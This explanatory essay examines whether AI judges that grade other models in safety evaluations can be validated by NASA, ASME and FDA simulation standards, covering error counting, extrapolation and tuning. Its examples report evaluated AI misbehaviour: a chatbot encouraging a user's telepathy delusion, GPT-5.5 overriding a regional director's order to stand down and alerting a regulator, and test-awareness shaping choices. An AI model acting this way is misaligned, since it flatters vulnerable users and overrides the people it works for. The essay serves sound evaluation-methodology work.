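# Validating AI judges by engineering standards when they replace human and real-world tests

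## What AI judges replace, and the vocabulary of validation

A model-graded evaluation is a test in which an AI model, rather than a person or a fixed answer key, grades the output or behaviour of another AI model. The judge is the grading model together with its prompt and scoring instructions (the rubric), and the target is the model under test. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, run these tests to measure what a new model can do and to look for harmful behaviour before they release it. People used to do most of this grading. Engineers faced a similar change when computer simulations began to replace physical tests, and they wrote standards for deciding when to trust a simulation. Whether an AI judge could meet similar standards depends first on what it replaces.

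*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures delusional sycophancy, which it defines as an AI validating and worsening a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of bringing the conversation back to reality. In one example, a user tells a chatbot that they can talk to their pet by telepathy, and the chatbot encourages the idea over five turns. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, uses the definition as its rubric and scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. A score of 7 or more counts as an instance, and the published result is the share of 100 such conversations that reach that score.

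The score stands in for the one a careful human reader would have given the same conversation. To check how closely the two match, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand. Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs (1 would mean that both put the transcripts in the same order), and the two agreed most consistently at the ends of the scale. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, an average of three to four each, so the correlation is better evidence about the judge in general than about its scores for delusional sycophancy.

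### Two substitutions

An AI model played the user who believed their pet was telepathic. Such a model is called an investigator, and it plays the user or the environment to probe the target. In Bloom, the investigator wrote the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), the user's messages and the results of any tools the target tried to use. So a judge replaces the human grader, and an investigator with simulated tools replaces real users and settings. The hand labels check only the judge's scores. A person who reads the transcript can say whether 8 was a fair score, but cannot tell from it how the target would have treated a real user with the same delusion.

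Two transcripts in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) show the difference. The researchers used Petri, an open-source tool in which an investigator stages a scenario and a judge scores what happens. In one scenario the target, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, monitors emissions at a thermal power station and can only raise an alert, which may also notify the regulator. In the standard version, GPT-5.5 found signs of falsified reporting and notified the regulator at once. It stood down when the regional director ordered it to, but overrode the order and sent a second alert when it heard that a false submission was an hour away. In the second version, the investigator revised each of its moves on advice from another copy of GPT-5.5 about what would look more like real use. This time emissions stayed within the permit, the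 plant manager remained reachable, and GPT-5.5 raised a single alert and left the rest to management. Even if a judge graded both transcripts without error, no one could learn from the grades which transcript is closer to how GPT-5.5 would act at a real plant.

Grading can also fail in ways that a more realistic test setting would not fix. Ahlqvist and colleagues had two judges score the same transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on measures that included whether it put a user's wishes ahead of its system prompt. On that measure, Claude Opus 5 never gave more than 4 out of 10, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave 5 or more to 17 transcripts, typically ones where Opus 5 rated Opus 4.8's conduct admirable.

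Each replacement therefore needs its own validation. The usual check on the judge is a sample of outputs that both the judge and a trusted reference have graded. Papers often call this labelled sample a calibration set. One check on the setting is to show a model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would pick the test transcript half the time. With Opus 4.8 as the target, it picked standard Petri transcripts in 2% of these comparisons and the revised ones in 7%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 10% and 26%. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier raised the average rate in a set of coding scenarios from 4.6% to 32.8% by giving the investigator real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The gap is large, but Ahlqvist and colleagues list the model's realism verdict among their unvalidated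 measures, so in practice the check on the setting depends on an AI judge that itself needs validation.

### Why developers substitute

The most obvious reason to replace human graders with AI judges is volume. For the system card (the safety document published with a release) on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigation sessions per model, some containing dozens of conversations. A judge scored each session on several dozen dimensions, producing on the order of a hundred thousand scores per model. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical answers that Google's search engine generates, used GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 answers against 41,180 rubric criteria. At one minute per criterion, a physician would need almost 700 hours to do the same grading.

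AI judges also save time and money. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to design and generate tests of four behaviours on 16 models, whereas earlier benchmarks had taken a lot of researcher time. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers justify AI judges and found four recurring assumptions: that the models can act as proxies for human judgment (one passage they collected describes GPT-4 as "a surrogate for humans"), that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap. Only scale and cost are easy to confirm from billing records.

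AI judges are also used because few people are qualified to grade some outputs. Medical answers need physicians, and long technical transcripts need people who can follow them. The same scarcity makes it hard to check whether the judge is right. In *Bloom*, jargon-heavy transcripts were among the causes of large disagreements between Opus 4.1 and the human labellers. Gupta and colleagues also advise against using *Bloom* to assess objective correctness, such as whether a solution to a hard mathematical problem holds, since the judge may not be able to tell.

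Developers use simulated settings for a separate reason, which is that the situations that matter most are rare or dangerous. They would not stage a real emissions fraud, for example, to see what a monitoring system does. They can make simulations somewhat more realistic. In most of Anthropic's audit, the investigator could give the target real tools on isolated computers, and it started some sessions from recorded internal use. Anthropic still lists realism first among the audit's blind spots.

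How much this matters depends on the context of use, meaning the question a model helps answer and the role its output plays in the decision. Anthropic introduced Petri's judges partly as a filter that brings the most concerning transcripts to human reviewers. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a miss may mean that no person ever sees the transcript. The same judge's average score serves a different purpose in a system card, where Anthropic advises readers to use the scores mainly to compare models because the absolute values depend on the scenarios included.

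### The engineers' terms

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines the vocabulary for simulations of spacecraft and much else, but a steel beam is enough to explain it. Rest the beam on two supports and hang a load from its middle. Elementary theory predicts the sag as

sag = F × L³ / (48 × E × I)

where F is the load, L the distance between the supports, E the stiffness of the steel and I a number that describes the shape of the cross-section. An engineer writes a program around this formula in order to avoid loading real beams.

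Verification checks whether a program does what its specification requires. The engineer works out one case by hand and sees whether the program returns the same number. For an AI judge, this means confirming that the grading model receives the right transcript and rubric, and that the software records the score the model returns. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, a GPT-4.1 judge scored 0.707 against physicians' grades on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts and has a maximum of 1. An earlier team had reported 0.709 for the same set-up. The close match is evidence that the study assembled the judge correctly, but it does not show whether 0.707 is good enough.

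Validation addresses that second question. NASA defines it as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses. The engineer hangs real weights on real beams and compares the measured sag with the prediction. A program can pass verification but fail validation, because a formula can be coded correctly and still be wrong. Likewise, a judge can apply its rubric exactly as written when the rubric doesn't capture what people mean by harm.

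Tuning, which NASA also calls calibration, means adjusting a model's parameters to improve agreement with measurements. If the predicted sag under 100 kilograms is slightly low, the engineer may lower E until the prediction matches the measurement. Agreement at 100 kilograms then can't validate the model, which has to be tested at other loads. With judges, the adjustable parts are mostly the prompt, the scoring threshold and the choice of grading model. Gupta and colleagues refined their judge's instructions on failures they had noticed and labelled the 40 transcripts only afterwards, which is the right order. Ahlqvist and colleagues annotated 65 transcripts, used them to choose between judge configurations, and cite the same 65 as validation of the chosen one. This reuse biases the result in the judge's favour, perhaps only slightly, and a fresh sample would have removed the bias.

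The measurements in these comparisons are the referent, NASA's word for whatever a modeller compares a simulation against. It can be the real system, a similar system or a more faithful model. A judge's referent is usually a set of human grades, but sometimes it is an answer key or a stronger judge. None of these is automatically the ground truth, which is the fact the evaluation is meant to establish, such as whether an answer is correct or an action is harmful. For *AVENUE* (2026), a benchmark for editing video with sound, 13 people compared edited clips. The main judge agreed with them 67.0% of the time, and they agreed with one another 71.1% of the time. A judge with these results may be nearly as good as a person, or it may make the same mistakes people do. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers have often collected human grades under vague instructions and shifting definitions,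 so a high correlation with those grades may be weak evidence that a judge is valid.

Researchers can avoid relying on noisy graders by testing a judge on models that have been given a known trait. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd traits, hid the instructions from the judge, and checked whether the models scored higher than they did without the instructions. The scores separated instructed from uninstructed models on nine traits. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers knew which models they had told to promote themselves, but learned only from reading the transcripts that the uninstructed model did so about as often.

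The domain of validation is the range of inputs over which a model has agreed with its referent. Suppose the engineer has tested the beam from 50 to 300 kilograms. At 3,000 kilograms the steel may bend permanently and the formula no longer applies, but the program still outputs a sag. NASA calls this kind of use extrapolation. People easily extrapolate with judges, often without noticing. *Does the Citation Matter?* used a judge that had been checked against physicians' grades on 34 criteria shared across many conversations. But 35,028 of the study's 41,180 criteria, about 85%, came from rubrics specific to a single conversation. The judge may well grade these just as accurately, but the 0.707 does not cover them. The same problem arises with a successor, which is a target newer, and usually more capable, than the models on which the judge was checked. Developers face this with every release.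 For example, Anthropic's judge for Mythos 5.1 was the older Mythos 5.

NASA distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is random variation that no study of the model will change, such as the small differences between steel beams from one batch. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as not knowing how rigid the supports are, which a measurement could settle. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same transcripts five times, Claude models almost never changed a score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal. Repeated scoring reveals this random variation but not an error that the judge makes every time. For this reason, Chehbouni and colleagues separate reliability (giving the same answer again) from validity (giving the right answer), and they criticize research on judges for concentrating on reliability.

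Credibility is the trust that all this evidence justifies in a model's results for a given context of use. Engineering standards grade it in levels.

### Counting a judge's errors

Correlation and agreement are convenient summaries, but they don't show which mistakes a judge makes. An invented sample of 200 labelled transcripts, with human grades as the referent, illustrates what to count instead.

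| | Judge flags it | Judge does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Behaviour absent | 16 | 144 | 160 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags, here 32 of 40, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, 144 of 160, or 0.90. Youden's J is their sum minus one:

J = 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0, a specificity of 1 and a J of 0, yet it would agree with the human grades on 160 of these 200 transcripts (80%). The judge in the table agrees on 88%, with a J of 0.7. If a judge's error rates are the same for two targets, the difference in their flagged rates equals J times the difference in their true misbehavior rates. So if one target misbehaves 10 percentage points more often than the other, this judge's flagged rates will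 differ by only 7 points. Statistical corrections undo that shrinkage.

For a judge that returns scores, all three numbers depend on the threshold. *Bloom* counts scores of 7 or higher. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 counts scores of 6 or higher when it measures whether a target's awareness of being tested shaped its choices, and 43% of transcripts met that threshold, as cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). A different threshold would give a different percentage for the same transcripts.

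The numbers also depend on how the labelled sample was chosen. Ahlqvist and colleagues annotated 65 transcripts, all of which at least one judge configuration had flagged. The sample therefore excludes cases that every configuration missed, so it cannot give a trustworthy estimate of sensitivity. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for analysing brain scans, reports a manual check of a random 20% of the judges' verdicts, in which reviewers confirmed 261 of 272 (96%). Random sampling gives missed cases the same chance of selection as any others. However, the reviewers started from the judge's recorded verdict, which can bias them towards agreement in a way that blind grading would not.

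### How far a judge resembles a surrogate model

In engineering, a surrogate model is a simple formula or statistical fit that stands in for a slow simulation or an expensive physical experiment. For example, an engineer might run a detailed simulation of a bridge joint at 50 combinations of load and temperature, fit a smooth surface through the results, and then evaluate the surface 100,000 times while searching for a good design.

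An AI judge has the same economics. A small number of expensive verdicts, from physicians or researchers, supports a very large number of cheap ones, which are only as good as their match with the expensive ones. The same engineering practices also apply, which are to hold some expensive results back from the fitting, check the stand-in against them, and run the expensive test again before relying on the stand-in for an important decision.

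The analogy is weaker between test points, where there is less reason to expect a judge to be right than a surrogate. Engineers can use the equations of mechanics to work out where the bridge joint's response is smooth and roughly where it will change character, but no such equations govern the step from a transcript to a verdict of "harmful". A surrogate is also fitted to the referent data, whereas most judges are general-purpose models with preexisting biases about what the criteria mean. Chehbouni and colleagues cite findings that language models often apply a different interpretation of a criterion from the one in the prompt, and fail to keep separate criteria such as fluency and relevance apart.

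Inputs are the other weak point, because free text has no axes on which to plot the tested region and no agreed measure of distance. With load and temperature, an engineer can plot that region and see whether a new case falls inside it. A transcript that is in another language, ten times as long, or from a successor model with a different way of writing may be near the labelled sample or far from it, and the judge will usually return a score either way. NASA distinguishes the domain of validation from a model's limits, which are the wider bounds within which it produces results at all. A language model can read almost any text, so its limits are nearly boundless.

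## What engineering standards ask of a model that replaces a test

How much checking a model needs depends on what people will do with its output. A formula for how far a beam sags needs little testing for a bookshelf and much more for a footbridge. Engineering standards therefore start with the decision the model will inform, then assess the model.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a standard of this kind for medical devices in 2018, called V&V 40 (now VVUQ 40, for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification). According to the drafting committee's slides, *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, the standard was meant to help engineers decide how much verification and validation a particular use of a model requires. Other documents already covered how to do that work.

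The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new medical devices, extended the standard in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), its guidance for manufacturers who offer simulation results as evidence. Pras Pathmanathan, an FDA scientist, went through the guidance's nine steps in an FDA webinar of the same title (2024).

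### From a question to a decision

One of the webinar's examples is a metal implant that may crack from fatigue, the gradual damage caused by repeated loading. In step 1, the manufacturer states the question, which must be about the real world, not the model. A usable question is whether the implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial load (a squeeze from all sides). "Is the device safe?" is too broad.

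Step 2 is to state the context of use. The manufacturer plans to combine simulations with fatigue tests on physical samples to estimate a safety factor. A safety factor is the stress the metal can survive divided by the stress it will experience, so a value below 1 predicts a crack. The statement also lists the model's main inputs and outputs, and any other evidence that will help answer the question.

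In step 3 the manufacturer rates model risk, which is the possibility that the model's results lead to a wrong decision and so to harm. The rating combines model influence, which is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong answer would be. When an audience member at the webinar asked whether this step rates how robust the model is, Pathmanathan said it does not. A manufacturer should work out the consequence from the question alone, independently of the model, counting both the severity of the harm and its probability. For the implant, the physical tests reduce the simulation's influence, but a fracture inside a patient would be just as serious whichever method had missed it.

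The next step is to plan how to gather evidence. Pathmanathan (2024) lists eight categories of evidence in the slides for the webinar, including checks for bugs in the code, bench tests (laboratory experiments on physical samples), and comparisons with animals or patients. The FDA doesn't rank them. It recommends that every submission include some evidence on whether the code is correct, on numerical error (which arises because programs solve their equations in small steps of time and space), and that the model reproduces real behaviour.

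For each piece of evidence the manufacturer picks out credibility factors, writes a scale of increasing rigour for each, and chooses a target on that scale to match the model risk. For bench tests, one factor is the number of samples. The lowest grade is a single sample, the middle one is several samples but too few for statistics, and the highest is a statistically relevant number. The ASME committee's slides give another scale, for how carefully engineers compare the model's output with the experiment:

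- they look at the two sets of results side by side;
- they calculate the differences;
- they also account for the uncertainty in either the experiment or the model;
- they account for the uncertainty in both.

A medium model risk would justify a middle grade. When the risk falls between two grades, the higher one is the default, although the FDA panel said a manufacturer may argue for another. A developer who reads a handful of transcripts and finds that the judge "agrees well" reaches the middle grade on the scale for number of samples, but only the lowest on the scale for comparison.

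The manufacturer sets these targets before seeing any results. In step 6, it argues in writing that the planned evidence would be enough if it comes out as expected, and the FDA encourages companies to submit the plan for comment at this point. The manufacturer gathers the evidence in step 7 and assesses in step 8 whether the actual results are enough. In step 9, it writes a report on the model's credibility, separate from the report on what the simulations found.

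Part of step 8 is considering how close the predictions come to the decision threshold. In an invented example, bench tests show that the real stress can be up to 15% higher than the model predicts. If the predicted safety factor is 1.8, the true one could be as low as 1.8 / 1.15, or about 1.57, and the implant still passes comfortably. If the predicted factor is 1.1, the true one could be as low as 0.96, so the same model is adequate for the first implant but not for the second.

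A validation plan may also be impossible to carry out, because the samples are too expensive or no one can make the measurement. In that case, the ASME committee advises redefining the context of use. For example, a manufacturer could add physical tests so that less depends on the simulation. This lowers the model risk, so the model needs less evidence.

Brent Craven, another FDA scientist at the webinar, said that V&V 40 has no method for giving a model a final credibility score, and that the decision often rests on a justification that can be somewhat subjective. The panel was also asked whether simulations alone could support a device in class III, the highest-risk class. Finn Donaldson, who leads a team of FDA reviewers, said they could in theory, but expected it to be quite challenging in practice because model influence would be at its maximum.

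### Whether the evidence applies to the use

A model can pass every laboratory comparison and still lack support for the decision it is meant to inform. In a 2014 draft, the ASME committee listed twelve credibility factors. Most concern the quality of the model, the experiment or the match between them, but the last is how far that evidence applies to the context of use.

Suppose engineers squeeze medium-sized implants in a straight tube and measure how much their diameter shrinks, and a simulation matches the results to within 2%. The decision, however, depends on the stress at the thinnest point of the largest implant, in an artery that bends with every heartbeat. The engineers have tested a different size under a different load and measured a different quantity. Measuring the diameter more carefully would not remove these differences. They need either an argument from mechanics that a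 model which predicts the diameter correctly will also predict the stress, or a test closer to the real case.

Sometimes no available test is close to the model's intended use. A metal implant can absorb energy from an MRI scanner and heat up, and manufacturers estimate the heating with simulations. Pathmanathan said in the FDA webinar that it would be very difficult to validate such a model on patients, so engineers validate it with bench tests. Applying the results to patients then depends on reasoning about what the bench tests and patients have in common.

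This was also one reason the FDA wrote its own guidance. V&V 40 implicitly assumes that engineers can validate a model with well-controlled bench tests planned for the purpose. The FDA wanted to cover models whose only available data come from animals, patients or whole populations. In population-based validation, for instance, a company simulates a group of virtual patients and compares the range of results with the range in a real population, without checking individual virtual patients against real people.

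AI judges have the same two gaps. The labelled sample may come from different kinds of conversation than those the judge will grade, and the human labels may record the wrong thing for the decision, such as whether an answer sounds reckless rather than whether it would help someone cause harm. A judge can correlate highly with the labels on that sample even when both gaps are present.

### NASA's levels

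NASA wrote its standard after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* and has revised it twice, most recently in 2024. It starts from the same two ratings as V&V 40 but defines five levels of each. The consequence of a wrong decision is rated negligible, minor, moderate, significant or catastrophic. For people, these levels correspond to no effect, first aid, minor injury, severe injury, and permanent disability or death. Projects set their own financial limits. In NASA's example, a cost above 15% of the programme's budget is catastrophic.

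The level of influence depends on what else the decision-makers know. For each of the five levels, the table lists the consequences that make a model a clear candidate for the full standard and those that leave the decision to managers.

| Influence of the model | Basis of the decision | Full standard | Managers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, controlling | The model alone | Moderate and above | Minor |
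| 4, significant | Mainly the model, with support from another credible model or from tests of similar systems | Significant, catastrophic | Minor, moderate |
| 3, moderate | The model and observations of real or similar systems, in balance | Catastrophic | Minor to significant |
| 2, minor | Mainly observations or another credible model, with limited support from this one | None | Significant, catastrophic |
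| 1, negligible | Mainly observations of the real system | None | Catastrophic |

Models in a single project can have different levels of influence. *The NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* (Zang, 2010) shows the ratings for nine models of Ares I-X, a test rocket. The models of its structure, guidance system and vibration had controlling influence, and the computer-aided design model had minor influence.

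By this measure, a judge has controlling influence if its scores alone determine whether a new AI model is safe to release. Adding a second judge would lower that influence by one level, but only if the second judge is credible. Data on how the new model behaves with real users would lower it further, but developers mostly get such data after release.

Once a model falls under the standard, the project grades it from 0 to 4 on several factors. The two that matter most for a model that replaces a test are validation, which covers how well the model has matched its referent, and use assessment, which covers how close the new use is to what engineers have already checked.

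| Level | Validation | Use assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Matches the real system in its operating environment, over its full range and for all outputs | Within the domain of validation and nearly identical to earlier uses |
| 3 | Matches the real system in a representative environment, over much of its range and for all important outputs | Within the domain of verification, with minor differences from earlier uses |
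| 2 | Matches a representative system, at points within the real system's range and for some important outputs | Within the model's limits, with moderate differences from earlier uses |
| 1 | The problem is clear, and the concepts behind the model are correct and address it | The model's type, purpose and assumptions suit the use, but the use is new or very different |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

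In the row for level 3, the domain of verification is the range of inputs over which engineers know that the program solves its equations correctly. A model has to meet every condition of a level to reach it. The two grades are independent, so a model with a 4 for validation drops to a 2 or a 1 for use assessment when someone applies it to a very different problem. The use assessment is NASA's version of the applicability check, and the project has to repeat it for every new use.

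Validation is one of five capability factors, which a project grades before it releases a model for use. The other four are the pedigree of the data behind the model, verification, technical review, and management of the development process. Use assessment is one of six results factors, which the project grades each time the model produces results for a decision. The other five are the pedigree of the inputs, the uncertainty of the results, their robustness to small changes, technical review, and management of the process. A grade of 4 for technical review requires independent reviewers to reproduce the outcomes themselves.

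NASA tells projects not to combine the eleven grades, because the factors are largely independent and an average would hide a low grade on the one that matters. A model with a 4 on ten factors and a 0 on validation would average about 3.6, a high score, even though no one had compared it with reality. AI developers who summarize a judge in a single agreement figure run a similar risk, because that figure covers at most one of the eleven factors.

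The standard sets no minimum grades. Each project chooses its own thresholds, and when it presents results to decision-makers, it must report the grades and any gap between them and the thresholds. It must also report the uncertainty in numbers or words, or state clearly that no estimate exists.

Engineers may use a model outside its domain of validation, but they must then attach a warning to the results. In it, they must state which limit they exceeded and by how much, and assess the effect on the results. The project's guidance for users must also include obsolescence criteria, meaning the changes in the real system that would make the model invalid. For an AI judge, a new generation of target could be such a change, so a developer following this rule would have to say in advance how much a new target can differ from the old one before the judge needs validating again.

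### Three rules that bear on judges

Engineers may validate a quick model against a slower and better one when they can't easily test the real system. NASA allows this if the better model meets the requirements of the level the engineers claim for the quick one. For example, if a detailed simulation of a bridge joint has only matched tests on a similar joint, which is level 2, a quick formula fitted to that simulation can reach level 2 at most, however closely the two agree.

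The same limit would apply when a developer checks a cheap judge against a stronger one. Agreement of 99% would show that the cheap judge is a good substitute for the strong judge, but not that either is right. Evidence for that depends on what people have compared the strong judge with. A developer can check each judge against the next, but the last one has to be checked against evidence that doesn't come from a judge.

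Human grades aren't automatically good enough to validate a judge against. NASA requires engineers to assess the source of their referent data (the data a model is compared against), and how they collected and processed it, as rigorously as the validation itself. The vague grading instructions that Chehbouni and colleagues criticized would therefore weaken a judge's validation even if the judge matched the grades perfectly.

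NASA also requires conceptual validation before empirical validation. A conceptual model is the set of assumptions and descriptions that the program implements, and it should not depend on any particular program. For the beam, it includes the assumption that the steel springs back when the load is removed. Engineers have to show that the conceptual model suits the problem, which is level 1, before a match with data can raise the grade. This is required because a curve fitted to measurements without a theory may pass through every point, yet no one can say where it will stop working.

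The closest thing a judge has to a conceptual model is its rubric, together with the assumption that a transcript contains what a grader needs to know. If a rubric defines deception as making false statements, a target that misleads users by omitting information would get a clean score. Human graders using the same rubric would do the same, so the judge would agree with them and the validation data would not expose the mistake. Someone has to examine the definition itself before computing any correlation.

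A good rubric may not fully satisfy the rule, because no equations lead from it to a score. A sceptic could reasonably put every AI judge at level 0 for this reason. On a more generous reading, the rubric passes, but empirical tests become more important because, without a theory, nothing else shows how the judge will behave between the tested cases.

The third rule requires a project to assess both the general-purpose software used to build a model and the model itself. Many engineers build their models in commercial packages, and NASA notes that they sometimes give these packages too little attention because they neither develop nor manage them.

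A judge has the same two layers. The grading model is the general-purpose tool, and the developer builds the prompt, rubric and threshold on top of it. A developer who tests only whether the rubric is clear misses whatever the grading model brings to every task, such as a preference for long answers or for its own style. The grading model can also change without any edit to the rubric. NASA recommends repeating old tests after changes to a program or to the software around it, including the operating system. For a judge, this would mean running it on the labelled sample again whenever the version of the grading model changes.

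This rule is harder for outside evaluators to meet than for the companies that train the grading models. A company that uses its own model as a judge can search its training records for the cause when the judge behaves oddly. A university group that rents the same model can only give it inputs and examine its outputs.

### Do standards for physics fit AI?

One objection is that these standards were not written for AI judges. ASME developed V&V 40 for physics-based models, and the FDA's 2023 guidance covers only models built on first principles, such as the laws of mechanics. The guidance explicitly excludes standalone machine learning and statistical models, which include AI judges.

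There are good reasons for the exclusion. Two of the three kinds of evidence the FDA recommends for every submission concern whether a program solves its equations correctly and how large the numerical error is. Neither question has a clear meaning for a judge, which has no equations for harmfulness to solve. Mechanics can also justify applying results for a medium-sized implant to a large one, but no theory justifies assuming that a judge's accuracy on one AI model will hold for the next.

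The objection is weaker against NASA's standard, which is meant for models and simulations in general and allows conceptual models to be flow charts or written descriptions as well as mathematics. Even the FDA does not sharply divide data-driven models from first-principles ones. In the FDA webinar, Pathmanathan described a spectrum between the two that includes hybrids. For hybrids, the agency suggests separating the parts as far as possible and applying this guidance to the physics and other resources to the machine learning.

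The FDA has since adapted this approach to AI. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft FDA guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its procedure has seven steps, and according to a footnote, the first three (question of interest, context of use and model risk) draw on V&V 40. From the fourth step on, the evidence differs from V&V 40's. Companies describe the model, the data they used to train and tune it, and how they evaluated it, with more detail when the risk is higher.

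Two hypothetical cases show how the agency rates risk. In one, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants to use an AI model to predict which trial participants can safely go home after a dose instead of being observed for 24 hours. The decision rests on the model alone, so the model's influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from help, so the consequence is also high, and therefore so is the model risk.

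In the other case, an AI system uses images to check that each drug vial contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from every batch by an independent method. This lowers the model's influence, and the FDA rates the overall risk as medium.

The vials closely parallel an AI judge with human spot checks. If people grade a random sample of the outputs in every evaluation, and a disagreement can stop the release, the judge is no longer the only source of evidence and needs less validation. A one-time check of the judge, done months earlier on another model's outputs, would count as evidence for the judge's credibility but would not reduce its influence.

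The draft also addresses data drift, a problem that beams don't have, in which a model's performance can change when new inputs differ from its training data. It asks companies to maintain a model's credibility over its lifetime where this matters. Machine-learning researchers often call the data they use to choose between versions of a model "validation data". The FDA calls this tuning rather than validation, which matches the engineers' distinction.

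The draft partly answers the objection. It shows that a regulator considers the first part of the procedure, from the question to the model risk, suitable for AI. It gives less guidance on how much evidence is enough, because both worked cases stop after the third step. The cases also concern facts that someone could establish, by observing whether a participant has the reaction or by measuring the contents of a vial. It is harder to establish whether an AI model's answer was manipulative, and people may disagree about it after reading the same transcript.

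A further limit is that FDA guidance is not legally binding even when final, and this guidance was still a draft in mid-2026. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a page from the agency's drug centre, described it as a draft in June, as did the US health department's listing of the document in July. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported later that month that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. The agency's terminology has also changed. On a page from November, FDA (2026) calls the whole field "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

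According to the FDA drug centre, the draft drew on more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023 and on over 800 comments on an earlier discussion paper. In January 2026 the FDA also published ten principles for AI in drug development, written with the European Medicines Agency.

### Dissent inside NASA

Not all engineers welcomed such standards. In 2008 NASA asked its ten centres whether they agreed to adopt the first permanent version, and five said no. According to Zang, who chaired the working group behind the standard and so was not neutral, their main objections were that the scope was unclear, the paperwork was heavy, there should be no scale for credibility, and NASA should offer guidance instead of requirements.

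NASA's engineering board discussed the dispute in May 2008. The agency's chief engineer and its chief of safety, two of the three people who sign off on a launch, argued strongly for having a standard. The complaint about scope led to the addition of the matrix of influence and consequence, which limits the full procedure to decisions that matter. The chief engineer would not compromise on the scale. The reply to the complaint about paperwork was that only teams with immature processes would find it heavy. NASA issued the standard that July but let each programme decide whether to apply it.

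NASA's Johnson Space Center asked the aerospace company Lockheed Martin to estimate the cost of compliance, and the company put it at an extra 1% on its modelling projects. Lockheed Martin already held the top grade on a common scale of process maturity, so its estimate is a poor guide to what a less organized team would pay. AI developers who don't yet keep records of judge versions, rubric changes and labelled samples would probably pay more.

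The argument about the scale continued after 2008 and, Zang reports, dominated every discussion of the standard. Some engineers rejected any scale, some found this one too vague, and others wanted a checklist. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had its own checklist, preferred to look at numerical results instead of translating them into levels. It also pointed out that documenting the source of every input is difficult for a model with thousands of parameters.

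Engineers were also uneasy about reporting uncertainty. The standard let them state that they had no estimate, but Zang found them most reluctant to put that in writing.

The NASA standard later changed partly in the critics' favour. The 2008 version had eight factors and required projects to combine them into an overall score. The 2024 version keeps the levels but drops the overall score and warns against calculating one. Programmes still decide whether to require the standard, although NASA highly recommends it for models that support critical decisions.

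Zang also observed that NASA's centres were quite willing to impose the standard on their contractors but very reluctant to follow it in their own work. This is relevant to companies that validate their own judges.

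## Engineering cases: simulations used beyond tested conditions

There is a mathematical reason for NASA's rule that engineers must attach a warning when they extrapolate. Measurements from one range can fit many models, and those models can disagree by any amount outside it. The steel beam is enough to show this. Suppose two programs predict its sag in millimetres under a load of F kilograms:

straight-line program: sag = 0.02 × F

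curved program: sag = 0.02 × F + 0.000000003 × F³

| Load | Straight-line program | Curved program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 2.000 mm | 2.003 mm | 0.003 mm |
| 200 kg | 4.000 mm | 4.024 mm | 0.024 mm |
| 300 kg | 6.000 mm | 6.081 mm | 0.081 mm |
| 3,000 kg | 60 mm | 141 mm | 81 mm |

If the engineers' measurements can be off by 0.1 mm in either direction, no single test up to 300 kg will reliably distinguish the two programs. At 3,000 kg, the load is ten times larger but the extra term is a thousand times larger, so the curved program predicts more than twice as much sag as the other. A finer gauge would distinguish these two, but someone could then write a third program that matches the finer data and gives different predictions at higher loads.

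Agreement up to 300 kg is still useful because it rules out every model that is wrong in that range. Engineers need a heavier test load or a physical reason to choose among the remaining models. They can often find that reason in mechanics, for instance in the stress up to which steel returns to its original shape when unloaded.

### Where the tested region ends

With one input, the edge of the domain of validation is a number, such as 300 kg, but it is easy to get wrong when there are two. For example, engineers might test short beams under heavy loads and long beams under light ones. A long beam under a heavy load sags the most, and nobody has tested that combination, even though its length and load are each within the tested range.

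The problem grows quickly with the number of inputs. Tests that cover 80% of the range of each input cover 80% of the possibilities when there is one input, but only about 1.2% of the possible combinations (0.8^20) when there are twenty independent inputs. A new case picked at random will then almost always be outside the tested range on at least one input, even though the tests looked thorough on each input separately.

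### Estimating an error that no one has measured

Engineers call the gap between a model and reality, after allowing for errors of measurement, the model discrepancy. A standard way to handle it is the Kennedy–O'Hagan model, named after the two statisticians who proposed it in 2001:

measurement = model prediction + discrepancy + measurement error

The discrepancy can differ at every load. Statisticians usually assume that it is similar at nearby loads and less similar at loads farther apart. This lets them estimate it between the test points and put an uncertainty band around the estimate.

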